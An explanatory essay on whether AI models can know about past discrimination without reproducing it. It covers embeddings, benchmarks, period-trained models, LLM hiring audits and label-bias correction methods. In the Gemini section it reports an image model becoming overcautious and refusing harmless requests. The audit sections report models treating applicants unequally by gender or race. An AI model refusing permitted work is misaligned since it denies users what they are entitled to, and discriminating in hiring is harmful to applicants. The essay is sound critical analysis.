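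A student might ask a chatbot whether the firm paid men and women equally. Answering "yes" would be false and would hide how the firm treated the women. An answer can also go wrong by stating the managers' prejudice as fact, as in "Women earned less because they were less committed to their work." The chatbot can report the prejudice accurately by saying "the managers believed that women were less committed."

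Forecasting next year's wages requires today's pay gap, not the one from 1970. Suppose the firm now employs equal numbers of men and women, and pays men an average of $63,000 and women an average of $57,000. A forecast that ignores sex predicts $60,000 for everyone. It gets the total wage bill right but overestimates the average woman's pay by $3,000, so a pension adviser who relied on it would expect women to save more than they can afford. A forecast that accounts for sex avoids this error, but it becomes harmful if the firm uses it to decide what to offer new staff. The firm would then offer women less because women earn less, and next year's payroll would seem to confirm the forecast.

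Translation is a harder case. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so "o bir doktor" can mean that either a man or a woman is a doctor. Suppose that 60% of the doctors in 1,000 such sentences are men. A program that always writes "he" is right 600 times, and one that picks at random is right about 500 times, so ignoring the pattern lowers accuracy. But all 400 of the first program's errors are about women, and its readers will think every doctor in the translations is a man. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that a program can avoid guessing by offering both versions, which Google Translate has done. Programs that do guess tend to follow stereotypes. *GRUFF* (2026), a study of pronouns in German, found that language models leaned towards "er" (he) for some occupations and "sie" (she) for others in a way that suggested stereotyping.

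Finally, the firm might train a model on its old hiring decisions to rank this year's applicants. If the model uses the managers' preference for men, women will miss out on jobs. Leaving the preference out only makes the model worse at imitating the managers it is replacing. If the label instead accurately records an outcome shaped by injustice, ignoring the pattern can make the model's estimates less accurate, which is the reason to keep the estimate and adjust the decision.

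If each task had its own model, each model could treat the pattern differently. But people now use the same general language model for all five tasks, so a change that makes it rank applicants more fairly might also make it worse at history.

### Gender in word embeddings

Researchers met an early version of this problem in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers called a vector. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied a popular embedding that had learned 300 numbers per word from Google News texts. Subtracting one vector from another can solve analogies:

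man − woman ≈ king − queen.

The same arithmetic also gives

man − woman ≈ computer programmer − homemaker.

In the embedding, the occupations furthest towards "she" were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those furthest towards "he" were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". The researchers asked ten crowd workers to judge each analogy the embedding generated, and at least five considered "she is to nurse as he is to surgeon" a stereotype.

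Some of these associations reflect facts about the world that are surprisingly hard to learn from text. The phrase "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention a nurse's sex when it is unexpected. Someone who counted only these phrases would conclude that most nurses are men. The embedding, which uses much more context, placed "nurse" closer to the female words.

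Whether the association is useful depends on what someone does with the embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that embeddings could help researchers measure the gender associations in a large body of text, including ones that people do not admit to. They also describe a search engine that uses an embedding to rank the web pages of computer science students. If John's and Mary's pages are identical except for their names, the search engine may rank John's higher because the embedding places programming terms closer to male names.

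Their remedy keeps gender in words that have it by definition, such as "queen" and "father", and removes it from words such as "nurse", which end up equally far from "he" and "she". Deciding what to remove is not always easy. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but they are also related in meaning. "Receptionist" and "softball" are less related in meaning, and the researchers attribute 67% of their association to gender.

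This method may remove knowledge as well as bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that the altered embedding could still group related concepts and solve analogies. But neither test measures whether it still contains the information that most nurses are women, and the method deliberately removes one of the simplest ways to find that information. Wang and colleagues object more generally that recognising a stereotype requires being aware of it, even if the association, such as one between women and shopping, may seem harmful.

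The dispute is fairly easy to resolve for embeddings, because a historian studying how newspapers wrote about nurses can use the original embedding and a search engine can use the altered one.

### Gemini's images of the past

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot applied a rule suited to one task to another where it didn't fit. According to MobileSyrup (2024), users who asked for groups of German soldiers from the Nazi era got racially diverse soldiers, and some requests for America's Founding Fathers produced images of people who were not white. Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of the tool's responses had "offended our users and shown bias".

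Raghavan (2024), a senior vice-president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably does not want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model also became too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

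The first rule is reasonable when a request leaves people's appearance open. A model asked for a picture of "a doctor" has to choose what the doctor looks like, and always choosing the most common kind of doctor would be the same mistake as the translation program's always writing "he". A request for a picture of the Founding Fathers is different because it refers to particular people. Replacing some of them with people of other races doesn't help the groups that eighteenth-century politics excluded, and it hides their exclusion.

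Raghavan blames the tuning, so the episode does not show that the underlying image model had learned false history. The model may have been able to draw the soldiers accurately. If so, it still contained the historical pattern, but users could not get accurate images when they had good reason to want them.

### Testing for difference awareness

Wang and colleagues argue that Gemini's error is part of a wider problem, because most fairness tests for language models reward treating all groups alike. This was true of 32 of the 37 existing tests they reviewed. The researchers call the ability to recognise meaningful differences between groups "difference awareness", and they built eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions to measure it.

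Four of the sets are descriptive, with questions about facts, such as which group was overrepresented in an occupation in 2020, or when American law lets an employer treat people differently. One question concerns a clothing shop that bans headwear for its staff. The shop may forbid an applicant to wear a baseball cap but not a hijab, because employers must make reasonable allowance for religious practice. The other four are normative, meaning that the answers depend on values. Their questions include whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black or white Americans into a given occupation, and which of two assumptions about people would be more harmful.

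In half the questions in each set, the right answer picks out one group. In the other half, the right answer treats both alike. Wang and colleagues calculate two scores:

- **Difference awareness** is the share of the first half for which the model picks the right group.
- **Contextual awareness** takes all those correct picks and divides them by the same number plus the times the model wrongly picked a group in the second half.

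A model that picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the other 1,000, scores 0.6 for difference awareness and 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75 for contextual awareness.

The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on earlier fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

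They also tried four prompts that other researchers had designed to reduce bias, such as an instruction to avoid stereotypes. On three of the larger models, these prompts lowered difference awareness in almost every set. They even made factual answers wrong. After a reminder to be fair, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to treat groups differently where they should not.

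The descriptive results are more informative because their questions have answers that anyone can check. A low score on the normative questions may reflect only a different opinion. Someone who knows that Black Americans are underrepresented among management analysts, but opposes recruiting by race, would choose "no additional effort" and get the question wrong. Wang and colleagues accept that people may prefer other values, and advise users to choose the sets that suit their purpose instead of averaging all eight.

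### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers want a model to keep the prejudices of its period. They train language models only on text written before a certain date, mainly to avoid hindsight. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare a modern model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war that followed. They think no prompt can fully remove such knowledge. They argue that training only on texts from before fixed cutoff dates, as they did with their Ranke-4B models, reproduces the beliefs, uncertainties and moral judgements of a period more reliably.

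Some evidence suggests that prompting is not enough. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, 2025) found that a modern model given examples of period prose still did not match the style of the period. Further training on period text produced imitations that fooled an automated judge but not human readers. The experiment tested style, so it is only indirect evidence about beliefs. A model that writes like a modern author might still describe the opinions of 1913 correctly.

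Other projects have different aims, and the prejudice their models learn is mostly a by-product. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a model trained on English text from before 1931. They want to know whether it can anticipate later events or inventions, and whether it can learn to program from a few examples without having encountered a digital computer. They warn that its output can offend because it reflects the culture and values of its sources. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, give a similar warning about their TypewriterLM, which they hope will also help researchers study past language, culture and social values.

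*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) gives the clearest defence of keeping the prejudice. It describes three small models trained on Polish print from before 1918. Prompted with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one of them wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spread drunkenness and was unfit for public office, a stock figure of the antisemitic press. The paper argues that suppressing such output would make the models less valuable for historical research, because the newspapers printed such things.

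The paper also tested prompts that mention no group. The largest model named a national, ethnic or religious group in 320 of 2,577 continuations. The author read 32 of those 320 and judged three to be prejudiced. This suggests that roughly 1% of all continuations were prejudiced, but with so few read, the true share could easily be a few times higher or lower.

These models are imperfect measures of past prejudice, partly because modern attitudes can leak into them. Levine and colleagues used recent Claude models to judge talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, which they admit shaped its behaviour anachronistically. If talkie gives a mild answer about women's work, the mildness may reflect attitudes from 1930 or from 2026. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this leakage by limiting their training answers to words from the historical source passage, plus a short list of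 words such as "the". They still think leaked modern values would be hard to detect.

Print is also a skewed sample of what people thought. Almost four-fifths of the text behind *Wieszcz-XIX* comes from one digital library, and few of the people the newspapers insulted can have had much say in what the papers printed. A historian can use such a model as evidence about newspapers, but should be careful about treating it as evidence about the whole population.

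The developers of these models limit the harm by controlling how others use them. *Wieszcz-XIX* comes with a content warning and terms of use, and it advises against offering the model as a public chat service without a filter and a visible explanation of what it is. Luo and colleagues promise safety warnings and guardrails for later public releases. Historians can then study the prejudice without the public mistaking it for advice.

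### Language models as hiring screeners

If language models copied the record of past hiring, they would prefer the groups that employers have preferred. Researchers have tested this by running audit studies on models instead of employers. The results vary, but many recent models do not show this preference.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models for racial bias and 13 for gender bias, using more than 24,000 pairs of applications for each model. The older GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while the models from 2024 onward favoured women or showed no gap. Racial bias also reversed direction between generations. The paper hypothesises that early models reproduced a preference for white applicants learned in pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text. It suggests that post-training, when developers adjust the model's behaviour, then pushed later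 models towards favouring names associated with minorities, before better methods brought them closer to neutral.

American employers still favoured white applicants in 2020, so a model that favours minority names is not copying them. The gender result is weaker evidence, because employers no longer seem to prefer men in most jobs, and a slight preference for women would be close to their current behaviour. The audits also don't establish that post-training caused the change. Rozado found that all the models in one set of tests consistently favoured women, but is unsure whether this comes from pretraining, post-training or something else.

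The measured bias also depends on how the researcher puts the question. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* gave models two CVs at once and made them choose the better candidate. Rozado (2026) reports that in such comparisons models more often chose the CV with a woman's name, across a range of professions, but that their assessments were close to equal when they scored each CV separately. These findings are compatible. If a model gives every woman 81 points and every equally qualified man 80.9, the average scores are almost identical, yet the woman wins every comparison. An employer who hires from the top of the list could therefore have a large bias in hiring that is barely visible in the average scores.

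Not every audit finds that models favour women. In 2025, The Register's *Open source AI models favor men* described a study that asked freely available models to choose between an equally qualified man and woman for a real job advertisement. The models tended to follow gender stereotypes and recommend women for lower-paid roles. Llama 3 was an exception on pay, recommending women for jobs with advertised wages about 16% higher.

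A single model can depart from one old pattern while repeating another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, in some cases three times as likely, and rated her as more qualified. But they also recommended paying her less, with some models suggesting around 89 cents for every dollar they would pay the man. One possible explanation is that post-training had taught the models not to reject women, while their salary suggestions still followed what they had learned about women's actual pay. If so, the models were predicting what similar women earn when the employer wanted advice on what to pay her.

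Averages can hide bias against some applicants, too. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash score invented freelancers for various projects. The model gave most weight to skills, experience and reputation, but it penalised minority candidates more severely when they had a weaker reputation or only some of the required skills. An audit that used only strong résumés would probably have missed this.

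Current models do not simply copy the historical record, but that does not make them fair. A model that favors women does not help the women whom employers rejected in 1970, and it disadvantages men who had no part in rejecting them.

### Can one model keep the two apart?

For a language model, "knowing" a pattern can mean reporting it correctly when asked. A model that reports a pattern without acting on it would state that most nurses are women, but give a male and a female nurse with identical CVs the same score.

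There is good evidence that a model can describe a pattern accurately and still depart from it in its other behaviour. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) put questions from a survey of people to language models, such as whether medical doctors in a given country are usually men or women. The models' answers reflected the country's actual pattern, but when they generated media in local languages, they produced too many men. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to separate what a model can report from how it behaves, but here the separation did harm, because the models' ability to report the pattern did not correct the skew in their writing.

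Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models have the difference awareness that Wang and colleagues found lacking. In their view, a model that has to answer in one step treats everyone alike because that is easier. They therefore had the model first decide whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment, and then answer the question. They tested ten models on the four normative sets of questions. This method gave the best difference-awareness score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set, even though one rival method saw example questions from the same set.

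This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the difference-awareness score counts only questions where the groups *should* get different treatment. A model that always chose different treatment could score well without recognizing when equal treatment is right, and several models came close to always choosing it. Equal treatment was the correct answer to half of the questions about recruiting underrepresented groups, but in the first step eight of the ten models chose "different" for more than 96% of them.

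Zhang and colleagues also replaced the model's first answer, about whether the groups differed, with the correct answer or its opposite. For the questions about recruitment and cultural appropriation, the correct first answer led to better final answers and the opposite led to worse ones. For the questions about harmful assumptions and statements, the final answers barely changed, so getting the first answer right would not have been enough.

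The researchers' evidence from inside the models is also mixed. In seven models, they identified the artificial neurons that responded most to the "equal" label and those that responded most to the "different" label. Switching off either set impaired the matching kind of answer much more than switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. This suggests that the two kinds of treatment depend on partly separate mechanisms. But the researchers found these neurons by changing only the label in the prompt, so some of them may just respond to which label is there.

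The strongest evidence against a clean separation between knowing and acting is that instructions about behaviour can also change a model's factual answers. The prompts that Wang and colleagues tested were meant to prevent unfair treatment, but they also changed models' answers about who works in which occupation. Similarly, Gemini's tuning for open requests affected historical ones. We don't know that the models lost the information in either case, but a student who gets a false answer about 1970 is still misinformed, even if a different prompt would have produced the true one.

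Separating knowledge of past discrimination from discriminatory behaviour therefore seems possible but unreliable, and success at one task is poor evidence of success at another. A developer who changes how a model ranks nurses should check afterwards that it still reports correctly that most nurses are women and that it gives the same score to identical CVs from a man and a woman. Both checks are needed because a model can become fair to applicants by getting the facts wrong, or can describe discrimination accurately while still discriminating.

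## Methods for keeping the pattern out of predictions

A firm that wants to train a model on old hiring records without copying its managers' preference for men can change the training data, the training procedure or the model's finished decisions. It can also pay for better labels. Each method depends on an assumption about how the bias got into the records.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equally good CVs apply to a firm, and its records show that it hired 800 of the men and 480 of the women. Two histories could explain these numbers. In one, 800 of the women could do the job, but a prejudiced panel turned down 40% of them. In the other, only 480 of the women could do the job, because a law had kept many women out of a training course that the CVs don't mention.

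### Dropping the protected attribute

The simplest method is to delete the sex column and train as usual. In the example, this gives everyone the combined rate of 64%. The method works if men and women with the same features deserve the same label, and if those features reveal little about sex.

The second condition often fails. For example, a column for girls' schools can bring back part of a penalty for women. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, call this the redlining effect. Their version of the method therefore also deletes the features that correlate most with the protected attribute. This makes the group harder to identify, but it can remove useful evidence. A firm that deletes years of experience because men have more of it can no longer tell experienced applicants of either sex from beginners.

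### Reweighing and massaging

Two other methods from Kamiran and Calders keep the columns and adjust the training data until both groups have the same rate of favourable labels. In their example, an employer hired four of the five men and two of the five women who applied.

Reweighing leaves the labels alone but makes some cases count for more during training. The documentation of a fairness library by Holistic AI, an AI governance company, gives the formula:

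weight = expected share of cases / observed share of cases.

The expected share is the share we would see if sex and hiring were unrelated. Half the applicants are women and the employer hired 60% of all applicants, so hired women should make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all applicants. They make up 20%, so each hired woman gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5.

| Applicants | Expected share | Observed share | Weight |
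|---|---|---|---|
| Women hired | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Women rejected | 20% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Men hired | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |
| Men rejected | 20% | 10% | 2 |

The two hired women now count as three people, and the four hired men also count as three. Both sexes have a weighted hiring rate of 60%.

Massaging changes some of the training labels. A preliminary model ranks the applicants, and the developer relabels the highest-ranked rejected women as hired and the lowest-ranked hired men as rejected. If four of five men and two of five women were hired, one change of each kind brings both groups to three of five.

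Both methods assume that the two groups would have had equal rates without the bias. Kamiran and Calders state this assumption explicitly in another example, where several researchers survey hospital patients and disagree about who counts as anxious. Equalising the rates makes sense there if the gaps between hospitals are more likely to come from differences between the researchers than from differences between the patients.

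Equalising rates does not necessarily correct the labels, even when the assumption is true. At the firm described earlier, 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women were qualified, and managers turned down 200 of the qualified women. Massaging changes 100 women's labels to hired and 100 men's to rejected. At best, it corrects the labels of half the wronged women, but the 100 men were all qualified, so 200 labels are still wrong. Reweighing adds no false labels, but a model given each applicant's sex and qualifications would still predict a 70% chance of hiring for qualified women and 100% for qualified men.

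If the panel was prejudiced only against women, it is better to leave the men's records unchanged. Blum and Stangl analyse a version of reweighing that increases only the weight of women's favourable labels, until the women's ratio of favourable to unfavourable labels matches the men's. In their model of prejudiced labelling, this recovers well from the bias, but a constraint called equalized odds does not. Equalized odds requires equal false-positive rates as well as equal true-positive rates. The best classifier accepts deserving women whom the panel rejected, and the biased labels count each of them as a false positive, so the constraint rules that classifier out.

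All these versions go wrong when the gap in the records reflects a real difference in qualifications. If a training ban left only 300 of the 1,000 women qualified, massaging would label 100 unqualified women as hired and 100 qualified men as rejected, although every original label was correct.

### Recovering unbiased labels by reweighting

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, derive weights from a theory of how the labels became biased. They suppose that fair labels exist but nobody has recorded them. The fair labels satisfy a fairness rule that the developer chooses, such as demographic parity. The people who assigned the recorded labels were trying to be accurate, so those labels are as close to the fair ones as the amount of bias allows. (They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two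 probability distributions are.)

If the rule is demographic parity, then for each group

fair odds = *k* × recorded odds,

where *k* is the same for everyone in the group, whatever their features. Nobody knows *k* in advance, so the algorithm searches for it:

- Train a model with equal weights.
- Compare the groups' rates of favourable predictions.
- If the women's rate is too low, give their favourable labels more weight and their unfavourable labels less.
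- Retrain, and repeat until the rates match.

Jiang and Nachum tested their method on a standard collection of handwritten digits, after changing the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". An ordinary model trained on these labels classified 88.2% of the test digits correctly. Their method reached 96.2%, close to the 97.9% of a model trained on the correct labels. But they gave the algorithm the correct share of 2s, about 10%, and an employer rarely knows the equivalent figure for its applicants.

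The single value of *k* is another weakness. Suppose half the women have strong CVs and a fair hiring rate of 90%, and the other half have weaker CVs and a fair rate of 50%. Managers turn down 40% of the deserving women in both halves, so their recorded hiring rates are 54% and 30%. The men have the same mix of CVs, and their recorded rates are correct and average 70%. To bring the women's average up to 70%, the algorithm needs a *k* of about 3.5, which gives the two halves estimated rates of 80% and 60%. Women with strong CVs then still rank below men with equally strong CVs, while women with weaker CVs rank above men with similar ones.

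### Correcting the loss for label errors

A developer who knows how often each group's labels are wrong can correct for the errors directly. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, do this by changing the loss used in training. As in the flip model, *r* is the chance that a deserved yes became a no, and *u* the chance of the reverse. For a person with a recorded yes, the corrected loss is

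[(1 − *u*) × loss against a yes − *r* × loss against a no] / (1 − *r* − *u*).

For a recorded no, the correction swaps yes with no and *r* with *u*. Averaged over many people, the corrected loss on the recorded labels equals the ordinary loss on the true labels.

In the example with the prejudiced panel, *r* is 40% for women and *u* is zero. Each recorded yes counts as 5/3 of a yes minus 2/3 of a no, and each recorded no counts as one no. The 480 yeses become 480 × 5/3 = 800, and the 520 noes become 520 − (480 × 2/3) = 200, as they would have been without the prejudice.

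The difficulty is finding *r* and *u*. Wang and colleagues train a preliminary model on the recorded labels and look for people to whom it confidently assigns the opposite label. The more such people they find in a group, the higher the group's estimated error rate. This can catch wrong labels that differ from those of similar people, but it will miss a consistent prejudice. If managers rejected every mother, the preliminary model will confidently predict rejection for mothers, and none of those labels will look wrong. The correction also assumes, as the flip model does, that errors depend only on a person's group and true label.

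The researchers tested the method by adding errors to five datasets. In the income data, the errors reduced an ordinary model's accuracy from 83.8% to 76.1%. The corrected loss raised accuracy to 81.2% with the true error rates, but accuracy was 76.0% with estimated rates. Both versions reduced the largest gap in error rates between men and women from 8.4 percentage points to about 1.4. On credit records of only 1,000 people, however, the correction increased the gap from 2.7 points to more than 11.

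A fairness constraint can also hurt people whose labels were correct. In one experiment, researchers flipped 30% of women's labels, in both directions, left men's labels unchanged and required equal true-positive rates. The model's accuracy for men fell from 80.4% to 73.0%. Some women with a recorded yes actually deserved a no. A good model would reject them and so appear to miss many deserving women, and it could satisfy the constraint only by becoming less accurate. Blum and Stangl's more encouraging result for this constraint covers only errors that change a yes to a no.

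Wang and colleagues warn that careless users may "correct" labels that were accurate. When they ran their method on the income data without adding errors, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.0%. The firm could make the same mistake on a larger scale. If the law really had kept women out of the training course, a correction for 40% wrongful rejections would raise the number of women counted as capable from 480 to 800.

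### Collecting better labels

The most direct remedy for a bad label is to decide what the model should predict, measure that or something closer to it than the old label, and train on the new data. Obermeyer and colleagues did this when they replaced patients' costs with measures of their health. This method doesn't require a theory of how the old labels went wrong, as long as the new measure is free of the old bias.

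Better labels can be too expensive to collect for everyone. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, suggest collecting them for a small sample, which may be too small to train a model but large enough to compare models. If even that is impossible, they recommend simulating the true label under a range of plausible assumptions to see which choices remain sound across them.

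A sample could also supply the error rates for the corrected loss. Suppose independent assessors reread 125 of the women's files and judge that 100 of the women deserved a job, and the managers had turned down 40 of those 100. The estimated rate of wrongful rejection is 40%, but with so few files, the true rate could easily be 30% or 50%. A recorded hiring rate of 30% might then correspond to a fair rate anywhere from 43% to 60%. And if the assessors share the managers' prejudice, they will agree with many of the wrongful rejections and the estimate will be too low.

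### Eight methods on fair test data

Legast and colleagues tried eight methods on their student records. They trained models on data they had biased against men and tested them on the undistorted records. Three of the methods were reweighing, massaging and deleting the sex column. The other five adjusted a trained model's decisions. Three of those five reversed borderline decisions, in favour of men and against women, until the model met a chosen fairness target, and the other two aimed to equalise error rates for men and women.

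| Method | With biased labels | With people missing selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Mostly helped, but could hurt accuracy when the bias was heavy | Worked very well |
| Massaging | Improved fairness, with mixed effects on accuracy | Overcorrected or made the bias worse |
| Deleting the sex column | Usually helped, unless the bias affected most of the people | Often among the best |
| Reversing borderline decisions to equalise selection rates | Best for moderate and heavy bias | Overcorrected or made the bias worse |
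| Equalising error rates | Mixed or harmful | Mixed or harmful |

The example of the archivist who lost the files of 286 successful women shows why reweighing suits selection bias and massaging does not. The remaining labels, for 1,000 men and 714 women, are all correct. Reweighing equalizes the hiring rates without changing any labels, so a model trained with data on who is qualified can still learn the right rule. Massaging would introduce label bias by marking about 83 unqualified women as hired and about 83 qualified men as rejected.

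The direction of the bias also matters. When men with low marks are missing, the men who remain look better than men in general. Massaging and the methods that reverse borderline decisions were designed to change results only in men's favour, so they made this error worse.

In a study by Legast and colleagues, biased test data would have led a developer to choose the wrong method. They added label bias to records from a science and technology course where 82% of the students were men, then tested the models on both the original, fair records and the biased ones. Massaging and deleting the sex column looked good on the biased records but lost a lot of accuracy on the fair ones, as did one of the methods for equalising error rates. Two of the methods that reversed borderline decisions looked poor on the biased records but were the best on the fair ones. With selection bias, reweighing improved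 both fairness and accuracy on the fair records, but on the biased ones it seemed to reduce accuracy without making selection rates more equal.

Some methods look better in these results than they would with a typical archive. Men and women passed at similar rates in the original records, so methods designed to equalise pass rates had the right target. Legast and colleagues expect that deleting the sex column would have worked less well if the other features had been more closely related to sex.

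### Why fewer features can predict better

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that when a label is biased, adding a feature can improve a model's predictions of the label while making its predictions of the target construct worse. Developers therefore take a risk when they give a model every feature they have, as they often do, on the theory that training will ignore the useless ones.

Suppose two districts have 120 residents each. In both, 60 people commit one offence every year and the other 60 never do. Police catch three-quarters of the offenders in the first district and a third of those in the second. Now consider the residents with no arrest last year:

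| | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with no arrest last year | 75 | 100 |
| Offenders among them | 15 (20%) | 40 (40%) |
| Chance of arrest next year | 15% | 13% |

Among people with clean records, a model trained to predict arrests will give higher scores to those from the heavily policed district if its inputs include where people live. These scores predict arrest correctly, but the people from that district are only half as likely to offend as the others, because a clean record is better evidence of innocence there. Without the district column, the model gives everyone with a clean record the same score, so it doesn't rank the people less likely to offend as higher risk.

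The general rule is to leave out a feature if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is related to the label in one direction and to the target construct in the other. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving out such a feature improves predictions of the target construct when the model's output is linear in the feature. They also prove that extra features help when the label differs from the target construct only by random error unrelated to the features.

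A developer can check how a feature relates to the label in the records, but usually has to assume how it relates to the target construct. Researchers who studied 25,918 people arrested for felonies in an American county had to simulate who went on to offend. Adding the location of the arrest made predictions of offending worse if they assumed that people from heavily policed areas offended less than otherwise similar people elsewhere, but improved them if they assumed that those people offended sufficiently more.

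The health data from Obermeyer and colleagues allowed a better test, because they include later illness as well as costs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the existing cost labels to train two models to predict costs. One model used 150 features, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic facts such as race. However many places the care program had, the smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it enrolled more Black patients.

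### Admissions decisions from text

Choosing features is harder when the data are essays and reference letters. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studies this problem using 1,112 applications to a large master's program in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated those scores as the truth. They then created biased labels by adding random amounts to men's scores and subtracting random amounts from women's. The average amount, *b*, ranged from 0 to 2.5 points, so at the highest setting a woman's label was on average five points lower than that of an equally good man.

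They turned each applicant's résumé, essays, letters and transcripts into text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent whole documents the way word embeddings represent words. A model learned to predict the biased scores from about 1,000 of these numbers and some structured data, without a gender column. But a second model, trained to recognise gender from the embeddings, did so almost perfectly. Its AUC was 99.6%, where 50% is chance, on the ranking measure that Ceccon and colleagues used for proxies.

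The researchers also ran an audit study on the model. They used language models to write a male and a female version of the applications, changing names, pronouns, titles, family terms and organisations such as fraternities. Switching from the female to the male version raised the estimated probability that the applicant was a man by 91 percentage points on average. The expected effect on the predicted score is

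gap between versions = gap with unbiased labels + 2*b* × 0.91.

With unbiased labels, the gap was −0.64, a slight and rather uncertain preference for women. At the highest setting, the formula gives −0.64 + 5 × 0.91, so the same application scores about 3.9 points higher when it appears to come from a man.

If the program admitted the top 20% by predicted score, the share of women in the admitted class fell steeply as *b* rose and was effectively zero at 2.5. The class's average true score also fell, because less qualified men took the places of more qualified women.

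### Amazon's recruiting tool

The model's slight preference for women when it learned from unbiased scores needs a different explanation. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings did not capture something relevant to admission that was more common among women, such as public service, and that the model used signs that an applicant was a woman as a substitute.

In a well-known case, an internal hiring algorithm at Amazon penalised résumés containing terms such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The usual explanation is that Amazon's past hiring was biased and the algorithm learned the bias from its records. An alternative explanation is that the algorithm lacked job-relevant information that was related to gender, and used words like "women's" as a substitute for it.

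An algorithm could learn to mark down women's résumés even when the labels are fair. Suppose a job requires a skill that 60% of the men and 40% of the women have, among applicants whose résumés otherwise look the same to the algorithm. Managers test everyone and hire exactly those who have the skill. The algorithm never sees the test results, so it learns to mark down any résumé that mentions a women's club. A woman who has the skill then gets a lower score for mentioning one, although no manager treated her unfairly.

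The two explanations call for different remedies. Correcting the labels would help if the managers were biased, but would introduce errors if they were fair. Adding the test results would remove the penalty if the managers were fair, but not if they were biased. Isley and colleagues present missing information as a possible cause and do not establish which explanation is right for Amazon. Either way, the algorithm penalized women for a word unrelated to their ability.

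### Four remedies for text

Isley and colleagues compared four ways to stop the admissions model from using gender.

**Orthogonalisation** removes the gender-related parts of an embedding, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for words such as "nurse". If this worked completely, the program would admit men and women in proportion to their numbers among the applicants, which is a mistake if one group is better qualified on average, as the women seem to have been here. The method admitted a class with lower true scores than the rubric method described below, and the audit still found a moderate bias.

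**Redaction** replaces names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender with neutral terms before the embeddings are computed. A model could still predict gender from the remaining text with an AUC of 81.3%. Redaction automatically passes the audit because the male and female versions of an application become identical once the words that distinguish them are gone. The model can still penalise women for subtler patterns in their writing, so passing the audit is weak evidence that it doesn't discriminate.

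**Marginalisation** scores a male and a female version of each application and averages the two results. It also passes the audit automatically, and it generally did better than orthogonalisation and redaction. But it admitted substantially fewer women than the rubric method, and a much less academically prepared class. The researchers attribute this to the forced correction. The embeddings gave women a slight advantage because they did not capture some of the women's real strengths, and averaging removed that advantage.

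**Rubric features** replace the embeddings with answers to specific questions. The researchers worked with the admissions staff to list 396 things that matter in an application, such as calculus grades, the strength of a recommendation and the clarity of an essay. A language model then extracted them from each file. Gender was much harder to predict from these features than from the embeddings, with an AUC of 61.7%. The method showed almost no bias in the audit at any level of *b*, and the classes it selected were the most gender-balanced and had the highest true scores.

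A model that used both the embeddings and the rubric predicted the biased labels better than a model that used only the rubric, but it predicted the true scores worse. Once a model has the rubric, which captures what the officers looked for, adding the embeddings mostly helps it reproduce the bias. This agrees with the earlier finding about fewer features.

The test gave the rubric an advantage, because the researchers had built the rubric from the guide that the officers used to produce the "true" scores. A second test partly addresses this concern. The researchers judged students who enrolled in 2024 by their first-year grades in quantitative courses, and the rubric again selected better students than the embeddings did. However, this test covers only people whom the program had admitted.

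The rubric can't protect against bias in the weight of a legitimate feature. Isley and colleagues give the example of labels biased against women, who are more likely to have worked in public service. A model trained on those labels may learn to undervalue public service, even though it belongs in the rubric. They tested a similar problem by giving extra points to applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men. The audit still found no bias, but the quality of the class fell as the bonus grew, eventually below that of the class chosen from the embeddings.

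The researchers acknowledge other limits. A good rubric takes a lot of time and expertise, and people may disagree about what belongs in it. Leaving out group membership also rules out uses that might be justified, such as in a medical model that needs it to estimate a patient's risk. The evidence comes from a single master's program, with bias that the researchers added themselves.

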